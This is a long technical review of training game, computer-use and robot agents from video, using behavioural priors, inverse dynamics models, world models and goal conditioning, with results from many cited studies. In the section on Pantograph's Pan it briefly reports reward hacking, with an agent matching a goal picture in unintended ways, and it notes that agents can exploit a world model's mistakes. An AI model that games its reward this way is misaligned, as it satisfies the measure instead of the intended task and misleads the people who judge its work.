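The easier version also helped standard algorithms. Hafner and colleagues gave the same simplified controls to PPO, which is closely related to the algorithm Baker and colleagues used, and it earned an average reward of 5.1. Each of 12 milestones was worth 1 point, so PPO reached about five of them from a random start. An agent that started randomly with a keyboard and mouse had earned almost nothing, even with far more practice. The rewards and inputs differed as well, but this suggests that much of the behavioural prior's benefit is an ability to work the controls.

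*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* describes a newer agent, Dreamer 4, which again used the keyboard and mouse. It learned from 2,541 hours of the contractors' recorded play, without practising in the game. The researchers first trained a world model on the recordings. They then trained it to imitate the players' actions and predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as mining a log. Finally, the agent practised by reinforcement learning inside the world model. It found a diamond in 0.7% of 60-minute episodes.

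| | Baker and colleagues' best agent | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 128 × 128 pixels | 64 × 64, plus item counts and health | 640 × 360 |
| Controls | Keyboard and mouse | Simplified | Keyboard and mouse |
| Human data | About 2,000 labelled hours and 70,000 hours of web video | None | 2,541 labelled hours |
| Practice in the game | Over 200,000 hours | About 1,400 hours | None |
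| Episode length | 10 minutes | Up to 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Episodes with a diamond | Almost 20% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Neither result shows that an agent can learn the original task from scratch. DreamerV3 used no human data but had simpler controls, and Dreamer 4 used the original controls but started from human play. A failed run doesn't prove that learning from scratch is impossible, but the prior made a very large difference with these controls.

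Dreamer 4 also relies on a behavioural prior. During practice, it pays a penalty for departing from a frozen copy of its cloned policy, but with the two policies the other way round:

0.3 × D(π ‖ π₀)

This version is large when the agent does something that people almost never do, but small when it drops a habit. In the crafting-table example, never opening the table again would add a penalty of at most log(1 / 0.9), or about 0.11, before multiplying by 0.3. The paper uses this direction to keep the agent within the range of reasonable behaviour. That probably matters more inside a world model, where the agent could exploit the model's mistakes by acting strangely.

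### Does the prior have to come from web video?

Dreamer 4 is a bigger challenge to the use of web video than to the use of a prior. The paper says that it used 100 times less data than the earlier work, but this counts all 270,000 hours that Baker and colleagues found, including what they threw away. Compared with the 70,000 hours they trained on, the difference is about 28-fold. That is still a lot, and even plain cloning of the contractors' recordings did better than the early-game policy. The table gives the percentage of hour-long episodes in which each policy obtained an item:

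| Policy | Wooden pickaxe | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-game policy from web video | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloned from contractors | 33.8 | 8.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Same, but told its current task | 86.5 | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Vision-language model, told its task | 94.1 | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0 |
| World model before practice, told its task | 97.3 | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0 |
| Dreamer 4 | 96.6 | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

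The comparison with web video is not quite fair. The newer policies received much sharper images and were trained on selected stretches of play in which contractors completed relevant tasks. The comparison also left out the policy fine-tuned on house building, which could make stone tools. Even so, a few thousand well-chosen labelled hours can clearly be more useful than far more miscellaneous video. Minecraft has those hours because OpenAI paid for and released them, and most software has no comparable dataset.

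Learning to predict video also helped with learning to act. Behavioural cloning worked better starting from the world model than from Gemma 3, a vision-language model with far more pretraining. However, the world model had already been trained on the same game, with actions included.

Web video could still be useful for training the world model. In a separate experiment, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* reports training on all 2,541 hours of video with the actions for only 100 of them. On two measures of how closely the predicted frames matched the real ones, the model gained 85% and 100% of the benefit of having all the actions. When the labels covered only the ordinary Minecraft world, it still gained 76% and 80% of that benefit in two other realms, which look very different. The experiment again combines a small labelled set with much more unlabelled video, this time to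 predict frames. The agent that found diamonds had all the labels, so the experiment does not show that 100 labelled hours would be enough to train an agent.

Another way to do without a behavioural prior is to avoid the keyboard and mouse. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), four general-purpose AI agents were given a programming library for controlling players. They wrote 2,783 programs and defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, after 27 hours and 605 deaths. None of the agents above got nearly that far. A language model that can write code may therefore not need a behavioural prior when it can control the software through such a library. The case for learning from video is stronger for software that people can operate only by hand, and for tasks that require fast reactions.

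### Asking in words

In the Dreamer 4 experiments, telling the cloned policy its current task raised its success at making stone pickaxes from 8.8% to 53.8%, without any additional recordings. But the instructions came from a fixed list of tasks, which the researchers arranged by hand into a route to the diamond. A more flexible approach would let people ask for anything in ordinary language.

Baker and colleagues tried this with their roughly 17,000 hours of captioned video. They split the video into 30-second pieces, converted the words spoken around each piece into a list of numbers, and gave the policy this list as an added input during fine-tuning. They tested each of seven sentences in 1,000 five-minute episodes.

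Besides exploring on request, the agent collected more seeds, wood or dirt when a sentence mentioned them. It did not learn to pick flowers or hunt when asked, and "I'm going to make a house" had no visible effect. The researchers considered the steering too weak to be useful in practice.

One reason is that a request has to compete with habit. By Bayes' rule, a policy that has learned perfectly from recordings with goals attached gives an action the probability

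π(a | o, g) = π(a | o) × p(g | o, a) / p(g | o)

where o is everything observed so far and g is the goal. The first factor is the behavioural prior. The fraction measures how much better the goal fits this action than it fits what people do on average.

This may explain why the agent often made a stone pickaxe when the request was for a wooden one. Suppose 98% of people with these materials make the stone one. Players talk about many things besides their next action, so perhaps the words "wooden pickaxe" are only twice as common when a player is about to make a wooden one. The odds of making it are then

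(0.02 / 0.98) × 2 ≈ 0.04

which is a probability of about 4%. The policy has learned correctly what the words imply about people, but it still does not do as asked.

In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) gave the request more influence over the agent's behaviour. They started from the same Minecraft policy and used clearer goals than captions. They picked moments in recorded play, treated the 16 frames at each moment as the goal of the play leading up to it, and trained the policy to predict the recorded actions given that goal. This is *hindsight relabelling*, which treats whatever happened as what the player was trying to do. The goals come from the recordings, so nobody has to describe them.

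To accept text, the system used MineCLIP, a model that matches Minecraft clips with language. A small network translated a written request into the kind of numbers that MineCLIP produces for a video clip. The researchers labelled 2,000 of this network's training clips by hand in a few hours, and the computing cost only $60.

The policy still tended to ignore its instructions, so Lifshitz and colleagues borrowed a method from image generation called *classifier-free guidance*. At each tick, the policy scores every action twice, once with the goal and once without it. The final score is

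(1 + λ) × score with goal − λ × score without goal

This exaggerates whatever difference the goal makes. In terms of Bayes' rule, it raises the fraction to the power 1 + λ. The best values of λ were between about 5 and 7. With λ = 6, the twofold evidence in the pickaxe example becomes 2⁷ = 128, and the odds become

(0.02 / 0.98) × 128 ≈ 2.6

or a probability of about 72%. A policy with guidance no longer matches how often people do things, even people with that goal, but it is much more likely to do as asked.

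With guidance, the agent collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood as it did without it. When given suitable instructions, it collected 3.3 times as much dirt and 4.4 times as much wood as the caption-trained policy, in half the time. Lifshitz and colleagues also trained the same network on their goal data without pretraining, and it learned to collect dirt but not to find and chop down trees.

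The agent was much worse at tasks with several steps. It almost never succeeded when told directly to build a tower or make planks. When the researchers first told it to gather the materials and then changed the instruction, it built a tower 50% of the time and made planks 70% of the time. Wording also affected its performance, as it collected an average of 9.2 blocks when told "Get dirt" and 26.7 when given a longer prompt that repeated the request in several ways.

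### A picture of the result

Pantograph builds goals into pretraining. Its model Pan, released in July 2026, has 4 billion weights. Alex, one of the company's founders, wrote in an online discussion that Pan learned from about 500,000 hours of Minecraft video, roughly seven times as much as the earlier policy.

Pan's goals are later frames of the same video, so this is hindsight relabelling again. *STEVE-1* needed recordings with actions to do this, whereas Pan's pretraining uses only frames. The model can learn from them which frames tend to follow when a player is heading for a goal, and a value function for reaching that goal. The chance of reaching it depends on the player, so Pantograph suggests that the model should infer the player's skill and habits from the video so far.

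Pan uses the smaller set of recorded actions only after pretraining, so the pretraining is free of IDM errors. The final step still needs labelled data that cover what the agent will have to do.

A good value function makes that final step easier. An agent trying to get a log would normally have to work out a long sequence of actions, but with a value function it only has to find the next action that makes getting the log more likely.

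This can also take an agent beyond imitation. Suppose that players who attack a tree go on to get a log 90% of the time, and players who walk past get one 20% of the time. If 30% of players attack, cloning those who ended up with a log gives "attack" a probability of

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.66

because many of the successful players walked past this tree and found another. An agent that chose the action with the highest value would attack every time. It would do better than the players if the values were right, but it would also act on any errors in them.

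NeuroAI Lab's *Robot Capabilities as Probabilistic Inference over Next Token Prediction* reports a similar benefit in robotics. Its model receives a goal frame and first predicts how long reaching it will take. The model chose actions much better with this estimate than with the goal frame alone.

According to Pantograph, Pan can fight monsters, search for particular objects, cross difficult obstacle courses and build structures to match a picture. The goals include extending a stone wall, laying a wooden floor, and harvesting and replanting a crop. This range is much wider than the caption-trained policy could manage, and Pantograph did not train Pan specifically on any of these goals.

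Pan's range of behaviour is better established than its reliability. Alex says the team built test environments after training, while looking for interesting things the model could do, which favours its successes. He also says Pan is much less consistent than the scripted characters in ordinary games, although it can behave in more varied ways.

Pictures also have drawbacks as instructions. Pan does not yet accept language, so a user has to supply an image of the result, and the image also specifies details the user may not care about. When Lifshitz and colleagues asked their agent for a tower using a clip of one made from logs, it sometimes gathered wood first, although dirt would have worked. An agent can also match a picture in unintended ways, and Pantograph includes reward hacking among its results.

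## One recipe for many games and for ordinary computers

The sixth premise, that the recipe carries over to other domains, needs evidence from other games and other software. It also depends on what "general" means:

| Kind of generality | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Many tasks | The game or program, and its controls | What the agent does, such as chopping trees or hunting |
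| Many worlds | The controls | The game or program, and what each key does in it |
| Many interfaces | The kind of activity | The controls themselves, such as a keyboard or a robot arm |

The Minecraft agent showed only that one policy can do many tasks in one world. A change of interface matters mostly for robots, whose bodies differ from those of the people in the videos. For games and office software, the open question is whether the recipe works in many worlds, especially ones missing from the training data.

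Computer games mostly use the same keyboard and mouse, so recordings from different games can share one list of actions. But the same key can do different things, such as making a character jump in one game and pulling the handbrake in another. Suppose a player jumps in a game that the IDM has never seen, and the space bar was the jump key in 80% of the games in the labelled seed. Without other evidence, an ideal IDM gives the space bar a probability of 0.8. If this game uses a different key, about 80% of its jumps get the wrong label. A policy cloned from those labels will usually press the space bar when it should jump, and the character won't jump.

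### Labelling a game the model has never seen

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained a single IDM on many games in *D2E* to test whether it could label the actions in new ones. Fourteen people recorded 335 hours of play in 31 games within a month, and training the IDM cost about $800 in computing.

Most IDMs label every tick, including the many in which the player does nothing new. This one takes in a stream of events, such as screen updates and key presses, and predicts the next keyboard or mouse event and when it happens. Skipping the empty ticks lets it fit more of the recording into its limited input.

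The IDM also sees a little of what happened after each action. Choi and colleagues varied how far ahead it could see and measured the results on six of its training games:

| Look-ahead | Keyboard accuracy | Correlation with true horizontal mouse movement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 0.11 |
| 50 milliseconds | 49% | 0.80 |
| 100 milliseconds | 73% | 0.80 |
| 150 milliseconds | 77% | 0.89 |

With no look-ahead, the model is in effect a policy. Adding a tenth of a second of look-ahead nearly doubled its keyboard accuracy, a much clearer advantage for IDMs than Pillai and colleagues found in Trackmania.

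Data from other games helped too. On all six games, the general IDM identified keys more accurately than a specialist IDM trained on that game alone. In Minecraft, for example, it scored 61% and the specialist 54%.

The harder test used two games not in the training data, *Battlefield 6* (a 3D shooter) and *Ogu and the Secret Forest* (a 2D adventure). The table shows keyboard accuracy.

| IDM | Battlefield 6 | Ogu |
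|---|---|---|
| Specialist for that game | 62.4% | 11.7% |
| General, zero-shot | 47.8% | 27.8% |
| General, given a short labelled sample as input | 52.6% | 28.0% |
| General, fine-tuned on the game | 58.6% | 26.9% |

The paper's text says the general IDM scored 63% on *Battlefield 6*, level with the specialist, but the detailed results show the general IDM behind the specialist even after fine-tuning. On *Ogu*, the general IDM did more than twice as well as the specialist but was still wrong most of the time. These results show some transfer to new games, but the labels are much less reliable than on familiar ones.

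The mouse caused a different problem. In *Battlefield 6*, the zero-shot predictions followed the pattern of the player's movements as well as the specialist's did, but their size was off by a factor of more than three. The same hand movement turns the camera further in some games than in others, and players can also change the sensitivity. A short sample with true actions reduced the error in size to 7% or less. Web videos have no such sample, because nobody logged the player's actions. Researchers could label how far the camera turned instead of how far the hand moved, but the agent would then have to calibrate its own mouse in each game.

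Choi and colleagues then labelled 1,055 hours of YouTube videos from 20 games. They used the labelled videos to pretrain a model for robots, so their study provides little evidence of how well an agent would play games after learning from these labels.

### One policy for forty games

In *Pixels to Play*, Yue, Green and colleagues (2025) trained one policy to play simple Roblox games and some old MS-DOS games. They judged by eye that it played most of its training games at a novice level.

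They also tested whether inferred actions could replace recorded ones. One policy learned from all their labelled play and another from only a tenth of it. A third learned from the same tenth plus enough IDM-labelled web video to match the first policy's total amount of data. They measured each policy's *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the average loss, on unseen recordings. The policy with little data reached 1.40, meaning it typically gave the recorded choice a probability of 1 / 1.40, or 71%. Adding the web videos lowered perplexity to 1.08, or a typical probability of 93%. The policy trained on all the recorded actions did better still.

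Inferred labels can therefore make up for much of a shortage of recorded ones, at least when predicting what people do. But *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, the team's 2026 study, found no clear benefit to how well the policy played when it already had thousands of hours of labelled data.

That later study extended the approach to more than 40 games, with a policy that runs in real time on a consumer graphics card. Covering so many games required a new way to choose actions. The Minecraft policy chose from a single list of 8,641 button combinations, but a keyboard with 100 keys has about 3.9 million four-key combinations alone, which makes such a list impractical. Yue and colleagues' policy builds each action from eight smaller choices made in sequence: four for keys, two for mouse movement and two for mouse buttons. Each choice can take the earlier ones into account,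 which avoids mismatched combinations.

The policy can also take written instructions. Those used in training were a vision-language model's descriptions of what the player seemed to be trying to do in the recordings. In a *Quake* maze with three buttons that open a door, the policy often missed one. The instruction "press the red button" raised its success rate substantially, though the researchers made only five attempts with the instruction and five without. They report that the policy follows only simple instructions similar to those in its training data.

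All the commercial games on which the researchers rated the policy's play were also in its training data. The study is good evidence that one network can learn many games at once, but the researchers did not test whether the network can play a new one.

### Reading the buttons off the screen

Some players show a picture of a gamepad in a corner of their videos, with each button lighting up as they press it. The habit began among *speedrunners*, who try to finish games as fast as possible, and has spread to other players. *NitroGen* takes action labels from these pictures.

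The researchers collected 71,000 hours of such videos from 818 creators. Software first finds the gamepad by comparing the video with about 300 pictures of common controllers. A neural network then identifies the lit buttons and the position of each stick on an 11 by 11 grid. To train this network, the researchers drew gamepads with random button states over game footage, which gave them eight million labelled frames without recording anyone's play. The network averaged 96% accuracy on buttons and an R² of 0.84 on stick positions when tested on the researchers' own recordings from six games.

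This method doesn't need to infer an action from its consequences. If a driver brakes in mid-air, the gamepad display lights up even though the car's motion doesn't change. But the method works only on videos with such a display. Most of these show action games, so the method is of little use for strategy games or office software. The labels also have some errors, because the display lags slightly and players can reassign the buttons.

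Early in training, the policy did nothing too often, which had also been a problem in Minecraft. The researchers therefore kept only stretches in which the player was pressing a button or moving a stick at least half the time, which left 40,000 hours. They also covered the gamepad shown in the corner of the training frames so that the policy couldn't copy the player's actions from it.

The data cover more than 1,000 games, but 15 of them have over 1,000 hours each and together make up more than a third of the total hours.

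The policy takes a single frame as input and outputs the next 16 actions. Giving it more than one past frame did not help, which the paper attributes to action games showing most of what a player needs to know at any moment. Relying on a single frame would be a serious weakness in a task such as the Minecraft waterfall, where the agent has to remember whether it has already emptied the bucket.

In tests on ten commercial games, the policy completed a fair share of its tasks without fine-tuning. These tasks involved fighting bosses, reaching set locations and using mechanics specific to each game. The game paused while the policy computed its actions, so the policy did not have to act in real time.

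### How much carries over to a new game

The researchers tested the policy on two unfamiliar games, a dungeon game seen from above and a 3D action role-playing game. For each test, they left the game out of pretraining, then fine-tuned the policy on a limited amount of data from it. They compared the result with an identical network trained from scratch with the same data and computing power.

| Held-out game | What the researchers measured | Relative improvement in task completion |
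|---|---|---|
| Dungeon game | Average over several amounts of data | 10% |
| Role-playing game | Average over several amounts of data | 25% |
| Role-playing game, 30 hours of data | Combat | 52% |
| Role-playing game, 30 hours of data | Navigation | 25% |
| Role-playing game, 30 hours of data | Tasks specific to the game | 5% |

The paper's reported gain of "up to 52%" is the best result for one kind of task in one game. The gain is relative, so it would raise a success rate of 40% to about 61%, or one of 10% to about 15%.

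The differences make sense given the training data. Action role-playing games account for 35% of the pretraining hours, while games like the dungeon game are less common. Dodging an enemy or following a path is similar in many games, so practice in one helps in another, but a rule that exists in only one game has to be learned in that game.

Pretraining on many games therefore helps an agent learn a new one, and how much it helps depends on how closely the new game resembles the old ones. Both comparisons involved fine-tuning on the new game, so they don't measure how well the policy would play it zero-shot.

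### From tutorials to office software

Ordinary software is a more useful test than another game. The usual benchmark is OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on a Linux desktop, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. The agent gets a written request, and a script checks whether the computer ends up in the right state. The results below use OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version.

Lu and colleagues started with about 10,000 hours of YouTube tutorials. A program kept the stretches in which a mouse cursor was nearly always visible, which removed talking heads and slides. In their IDM, one model marks when each action happened and its type, such as a click or a scroll. A second model then fills in the details, such as where the user clicked or what they typed. Reviewers checked 500 of these details on new tutorials and accepted 66%.

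The IDM extracted 1.52 million actions from 39,000 videos. Lu and colleagues trained a vision-language model with 7 billion weights first on these actions, then on a smaller set of human demonstrations with recorded actions. The table compares the resulting model with the same model trained only on the human demonstrations. AgentNetBench, the other benchmark, scores individual steps against recorded human work.

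| Training | OSWorld-Verified | AgentNetBench |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.5% | 38.5% |
| Human demonstrations only | 9.3% | 64.1% |
| Half the video data, then human demonstrations | 13.3% | 68.1% |
| All the video data, then human demonstrations | 15.8% | 69.3% |

On OSWorld-Verified, training on the videos raised the number of completed tasks from about 34 to 58. When the limit rose from 20 steps to 50, the success rate of the model trained on videos increased from 14.1% to 15.8%, while the model trained without them stayed at 9.3%. Tutorials are long, averaging 39 actions each, so the model may have learned from them to keep going after a mistake.

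It is less clear how much of the gain came from the inferred actions. Before each action, Lu and colleagues inserted a short explanation, written by GPT-5, of what the user was trying to do. The model could have improved because of these explanations, or simply because it saw many more screens.

### When bad labels do harm

*Watch and Learn* shows more clearly what the action labels contribute. Its IDM needed no human recordings, because a program browsed live web pages and logged about 600,000 actions, with the screen before and after each one. This is close to the self-taught method of Torabi and colleagues, which suits web pages better than Minecraft because random clicking soon covers most of what a mouse can do.

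The researchers used the IDM to label 53,125 tutorials for 69 applications and fine-tuned two models on the result. They then repeated the fine-tuning on the same videos with labels from TongUI, an earlier method that prompts a general computer-use agent to name the actions. On a test set of web pages, the IDM got 91.7% of actions completely right and TongUI 72.3%. If errors were independent, the IDM would label a 20-step tutorial without mistakes 18% of the time, and TongUI about 0.15%.

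The table shows success rates before and after fine-tuning. UI-TARS is a model already trained for computer use, and WindowsAgentArena is a similar benchmark for Windows.

| Model and benchmark | Before | TongUI labels | IDM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-VL, OSWorld-Verified | 1.9% | 5.4% | 13.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, OSWorld-Verified | 27.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, WindowsAgentArena | 18.1% | 12.9% | 24.0% |

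The less accurate labels helped a model that could barely use a computer but made the more capable one worse. Cloning can tolerate some mistakes in the labels, but it seems to tolerate fewer as the agent improves. Better agents will therefore need more accurate IDMs, or at least a way to discard doubtful labels.

An agent can also use a labelled tutorial without further training. For each task, the researchers searched YouTube for tutorials, labelled them and put them into the agent's input as worked examples. On OSWorld-Verified, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 19.0% to 22.0%, OpenAI's o3 from 21.8% to 24.3% and Claude 4 Sonnet from 43.9% to 45.5%. Claude's gain amounts to about six tasks and could be due to chance, although every model they tried improved.

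The frames alone did not help any of the three. Adding the actions improved results by 0.5 to 1.7 percentage points over the frames alone, and adding written explanations improved them by a further 1.1 to 1.9. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the explanations, so at least half of the combined gain came from a language model's interpretation of the video.

### Eleven million hours of screen recordings

In February 2026, Standard Intelligence announced FDM-1, the largest attempt to apply the Minecraft recipe to ordinary computers. The company trained it on an undisclosed part of the 11 million hours of video that its IDM had labelled.

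The name is misleading. FDM stands for "forward dynamics model", which normally means a model that predicts what an action will lead to:

p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ, aₜ)

FDM-1 predicts the next action from the frames and actions so far:

π(aₜ | o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

It is therefore a policy, and before any fine-tuning it is a behavioural prior.

The model's actions are key presses, key releases, scrolls and mouse movements. A mouse can move any number of pixels between two frames, so the company sorts each horizontal and vertical movement into one of 49 ranges, narrow for small movements and wide for large ones. The narrow ranges allow precise control when the cursor is close to its target. The model also predicts where the next click will land, which gives each movement a target.

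In Standard Intelligence's own tests, with 5,000 attempts per task at each stage of training, inferred labels worked better than recorded ones for mouse control, but not for typing. The policy trained on inferred labels also did better at operating menus and other controls and at a memory task with symbols, but improved more slowly on verbal tasks.

The inferred labels covered far more video than the contractor data, and for mouse control this outweighed their errors. The contractor data ran out early and began to repeat, so the company cut that training run short. Because the amounts of data differed so much, the comparison doesn't show that inferred labels are as accurate as recorded ones. But the recipe is meant to make up for label errors with more video, and this result is the best evidence so far that it works on ordinary software.

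There is less evidence for what FDM-1 can do. In the company's demonstrations, it makes a gear in the 3D modelling program Blender, finds a bug in a mock banking app and steers a real car by pressing the arrow keys on a web page. Driving is a new kind of task, but the model still acts through a keyboard. The company made the Blender demonstration on a virtual computer that it can copy mid-task, which allows many attempts from the same point. It reports only internal tests, with no score on OSWorld or any other public benchmark.

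FDM-1 might also need further training before it could be scored on a public benchmark such as OSWorld. OSWorld gives each task as a written request, whereas FDM-1 learned to continue recordings. Its training data do include transcripts, which the company intends to use as a basis for teaching the model to follow instructions.

### Leaving the labels out

The AI company Induction Labs argues that the need for action labels is the bottleneck. According to gmagazine, its model Photon-1 learned from 18 years (about 158,000 hours) of unlabelled computer demonstration video, just over 1% the size of FDM-1's training corpus. During pretraining, Photon-1 predicts a compressed code for the next frame, so it avoids errors from an inverse dynamics model. Pantograph's Minecraft model Pan also avoids these errors.

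gmagazine reports that Photon-1 beat Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on Induction Labs' own computer-use benchmark, and that it costs about a third as much to run. As with FDM-1, an internal benchmark is weak evidence, because the company chose both the tasks and the competitor.

Like Pan, this kind of model still needs some recorded actions before it can act. Its advantage would be greatest where the change on screen is easy to see but an IDM often mislabels the action, as with some keyboard commands.

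### The route through language models

The strongest argument against learning computer use from video is that language models learned it another way, from annotated screenshots and reinforcement learning. In the tests in *Watch and Learn*, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 43.9% of OSWorld-Verified tasks without seeing any tutorials. Jedi, an agent that uses o3 to plan and a smaller model to find things on the screen, completed 50.6%. The paper's best model fine-tuned on video completed 31.1%. These models are all from 2025, and language-model agents have become much more capable since.

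The gap is weak evidence about the value of video, because the fine-tuned models were far smaller. The leading models' developers also describe their training data only in general terms, so outsiders can't tell how many human demonstrations they used or whether any came from videos with inferred actions. Language-model agents may therefore already depend partly on learning from such videos, even though they seem to make that method unnecessary.

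Cost is a weaker argument for training agents on video of computer use than it was for Minecraft. *Watch and Learn* cites a dataset of 22,000 computer tasks recorded by people, which took six months and cost about $32,000, or $1.45 per task. A million tasks at that price would cost $1.45 million, which a leading AI company can easily afford. Paying people $20 an hour to record 11 million hours would cost $220 million. Video therefore has a large cost advantage only if agents benefit from millions of hours of ordinary computer use, and not just from a million well-chosen tasks.

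Language models can now produce training data for games as well. In *Game2Player*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent to adapt 568 web games so that software could read each game's internal state and measure progress on a task. Another agent wrote programs that play the games, and a vision-language model played them from screenshots. Both kinds of player reported faults, such as a key that did nothing, and the coding agent repaired them. Every action was known exactly because software produced it.

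The result was only 307 hours of play. The researchers trained a vision-language model with 9 billion parameters on it, giving more weight to actions that moved a task forward. On 50 games that were not in the training data, the model's average progress through a task rose from 14.3% to 31.2%. On GameWorld, another team's benchmark of 34 browser games, it rose from 30.0% to 53.1%.

*NitroGen* used 130 times as many hours and reported no zero-shot results on games held out of training. The two projects are hard to compare, though, because browser games are simpler than most commercial ones, and the model from Jiang and colleagues had already been pretrained on text and images. Each of their recordings also came with a stated goal and a measure of whether the player was getting closer to it, both of which gameplay videos usually lack.

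Other groups are trying similar methods. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) describes a policy trained by behavioural cloning on 150 hours of synthetic play in Minecraft and Roblox. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026), a small model first learns to copy a larger model's play in browser games, then trains by reinforcement learning on the games' scores.

Synthetic play is limited to what current agents and their programs can do. Existing videos show people using skills that no agent has yet, in software that would be hard to adapt for automatic checking. Editing a film or shaping a 3D model also involves continuous movement, which an agent that works from one screenshot at a time handles poorly.

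The most informative experiment would start from a strong language-model agent, train it further on videos with inferred actions, and compare it with the same agent after equal training on other data. Lu and colleagues came closest, but their model began at 4.5% on OSWorld-Verified, so low a score that almost any relevant data would have helped.

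## When the person in the video has a different body

The sixth premise is hardest to defend for robots. An agent playing Minecraft can press the same keys as the player in a video, but a robot learning to pour tea from a video of a person may have a two-fingered gripper instead of a hand.

Inferred labels can work well in robotics when the body stays the same, so the difficulty comes from the change of body. In *Semi-Supervised Vision-Language-Action Model*, He, Liu and Sanchez (2026) adapted a pretrained robot model to the simulated LIBERO tasks with recorded actions for 10% of the trajectories. The unlabelled trajectories all showed the same kind of robot that later did the tasks. A copy of the model supplied pseudo-labels for them, and a filter removed labels that didn't fit the instruction, the robot's physical limits or the surrounding frames. The average success rate was 89.0%, eight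 percentage points higher than from training on the labelled 10% alone.

### No true label to infer

The player in a Minecraft video took specific actions, even though nobody recorded them, so a model can try to infer what they were. No robot acted in a video of a person pouring tea, so the model has to infer what a particular robot would need to do to get the same result. That question can have several answers or none.

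The two robots in *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) each have two seven-joint arms, but one has hands with six degrees of freedom (independent ways to move) and the other has hands with 20. Six numbers describe the position and angle of a wrist, so a seven-joint arm can usually reach the same wrist pose with its elbow in many different places. The hand with six degrees of freedom, however, can't copy every human grip.

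Lee and colleagues also point out that even a perfect copy of the hand's shape would leave out how firmly to grip. Suppose a cup weighs 1 newton when empty and 4 newtons when full, and two fingers hold it by friction with a coefficient of 0.5. Each finger must press with a force of at least

weight / (2 × 0.5)

or 1 newton for the empty cup and 4 for the full one. The hand looks almost the same in both cases.

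### Turning the person into the robot

One approach is to replace the person in the video with the robot while keeping the movement the same, as Lee and colleagues' system RoboTryOn does. An inverse dynamics model (IDM) trained on robot recordings can then label the actions in the converted video.

The system first reconstructs the person's hands and picks out frames that are sharp because the wrists are nearly still. An image model replaces the arm in each of these frames with the robot, using a skeleton of the hand as a guide. A video model then fills in the frames between them, and the IDM infers the joint commands. The image and video models learn from robot footage alone, by restoring a robot arm that the researchers have masked out, so they don't need matching pairs of human and robot videos.

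The researchers tested the system on 11 tabletop tasks, with 28 attempts per task on each robot. They had 50 first-person human videos of every task. For four tasks, which involved picking up an object and placing it, they also had 50 *teleoperated* demonstrations per robot, in which a person steers the robot while software logs its actions. The other seven tasks had no robot demonstrations. They included pouring, brushing and three tasks that need both hands. The table shows success rates for a pretrained robot policy after fine-tuning on different data:

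| Fine-tuning data | First robot, four familiar tasks | First robot, seven new tasks | Second robot, four familiar tasks | Second robot, seven new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot demonstrations only | 47.3% | 3.1% | 69.6% | 1.0% |
| Plus human videos with a robot drawn over the arm | 67.9% | 8.2% | 63.4% | 7.7% |
| Plus videos converted by RoboTryOn | 75.9% | 73.0% | 79.5% | 46.9% |
| Converted videos only | 57.1% | 48.5% | 60.7% | 40.3% |

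The second row gives results for an earlier method that uses *retargeting*, which means computing robot actions directly from the reconstructed human hand. Its low scores on the new tasks show how much the labels matter.

Lee and colleagues had no true actions against which to measure the labels' accuracy, so they replayed both kinds of label in simulated copies of 66 scenes and checked whether the robot completed the task. The IDM's labels succeeded in 69.7% of the scenes and the retargeted labels in 34.8%. Retargeting usually brought the robot's hand close to the object but failed to produce a secure grasp. The IDM had learned from recordings of the robot's own grasps, so it tended to infer commands that suited the robot's fingers.

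The IDM was weak at judging wrist position, so the researchers corrected its estimates using the reconstructed human hand. Without this correction, success on the first robot fell from 75.9% to 65.2% on the familiar tasks and from 73.0% to 48.0% on the new ones. Many movements in the new tasks were unlike anything in the IDM's training data, so this is the same coverage problem that Schneider and colleagues found in Pokémon.

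The policy also copied the speed of the demonstrations. People moved about 1.25 times as fast as the teleoperated robot. Slowing the converted videos to the robot's speed raised success on the familiar tasks to 85.7% and made little difference on the new ones.

These results are strong, but they support filming people more than using web video. Filming a person took about a fifth as long as teleoperating a robot, and training on converted videos alone matched 50 teleoperated demonstrations per task at about a third of the cost. But the videos showed the same tasks as the test, from roughly the viewpoint of the robot's camera. A cooking video shot from across the kitchen would be much harder to convert.

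Another approach is to describe actions in terms that apply to both bodies. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, reduce a human or robot action to the pose of the wrist and how far the hand is closed. They pretrained a policy on human videos, along with one model that predicts what each action leads to and another that estimates how close the scene is to success. When the robot failed at a task, the models proposed and ranked corrections, which became new training data. Over seven real tasks, success rose from 40% to 81%. That gain depended on the robot's own attempts, so it is better evidence that human video can help a robot practise than that video can replace practice. The shared description also discards individual finger movements, which matter for jobs such as tying a knot.

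### A code for what changed

The second response is to train a model on unlabelled video to infer *latent actions*, codes that summarise what changed between two frames. Researchers then use a few labelled examples to map these codes to real controls.

The method behind much of this work is LAPO, short for Latent Action Policies. It has three stages, which Morin and colleagues set out as follows. In the first, two networks train together on all the video. One, h̃, looks at two successive states and produces a code, z = h̃(s, s′). The other, f̃, receives the first state and the code, and has to predict the second state. Training minimises the average of

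‖s′ − f̃(s, h̃(s, s′))‖²

which is the squared difference between the real next state and the predicted one. If the code could hold unlimited information, h̃ could simply copy the whole next frame into it. LAPO therefore rounds each code to the nearest entry in a limited list before f̃ receives it.

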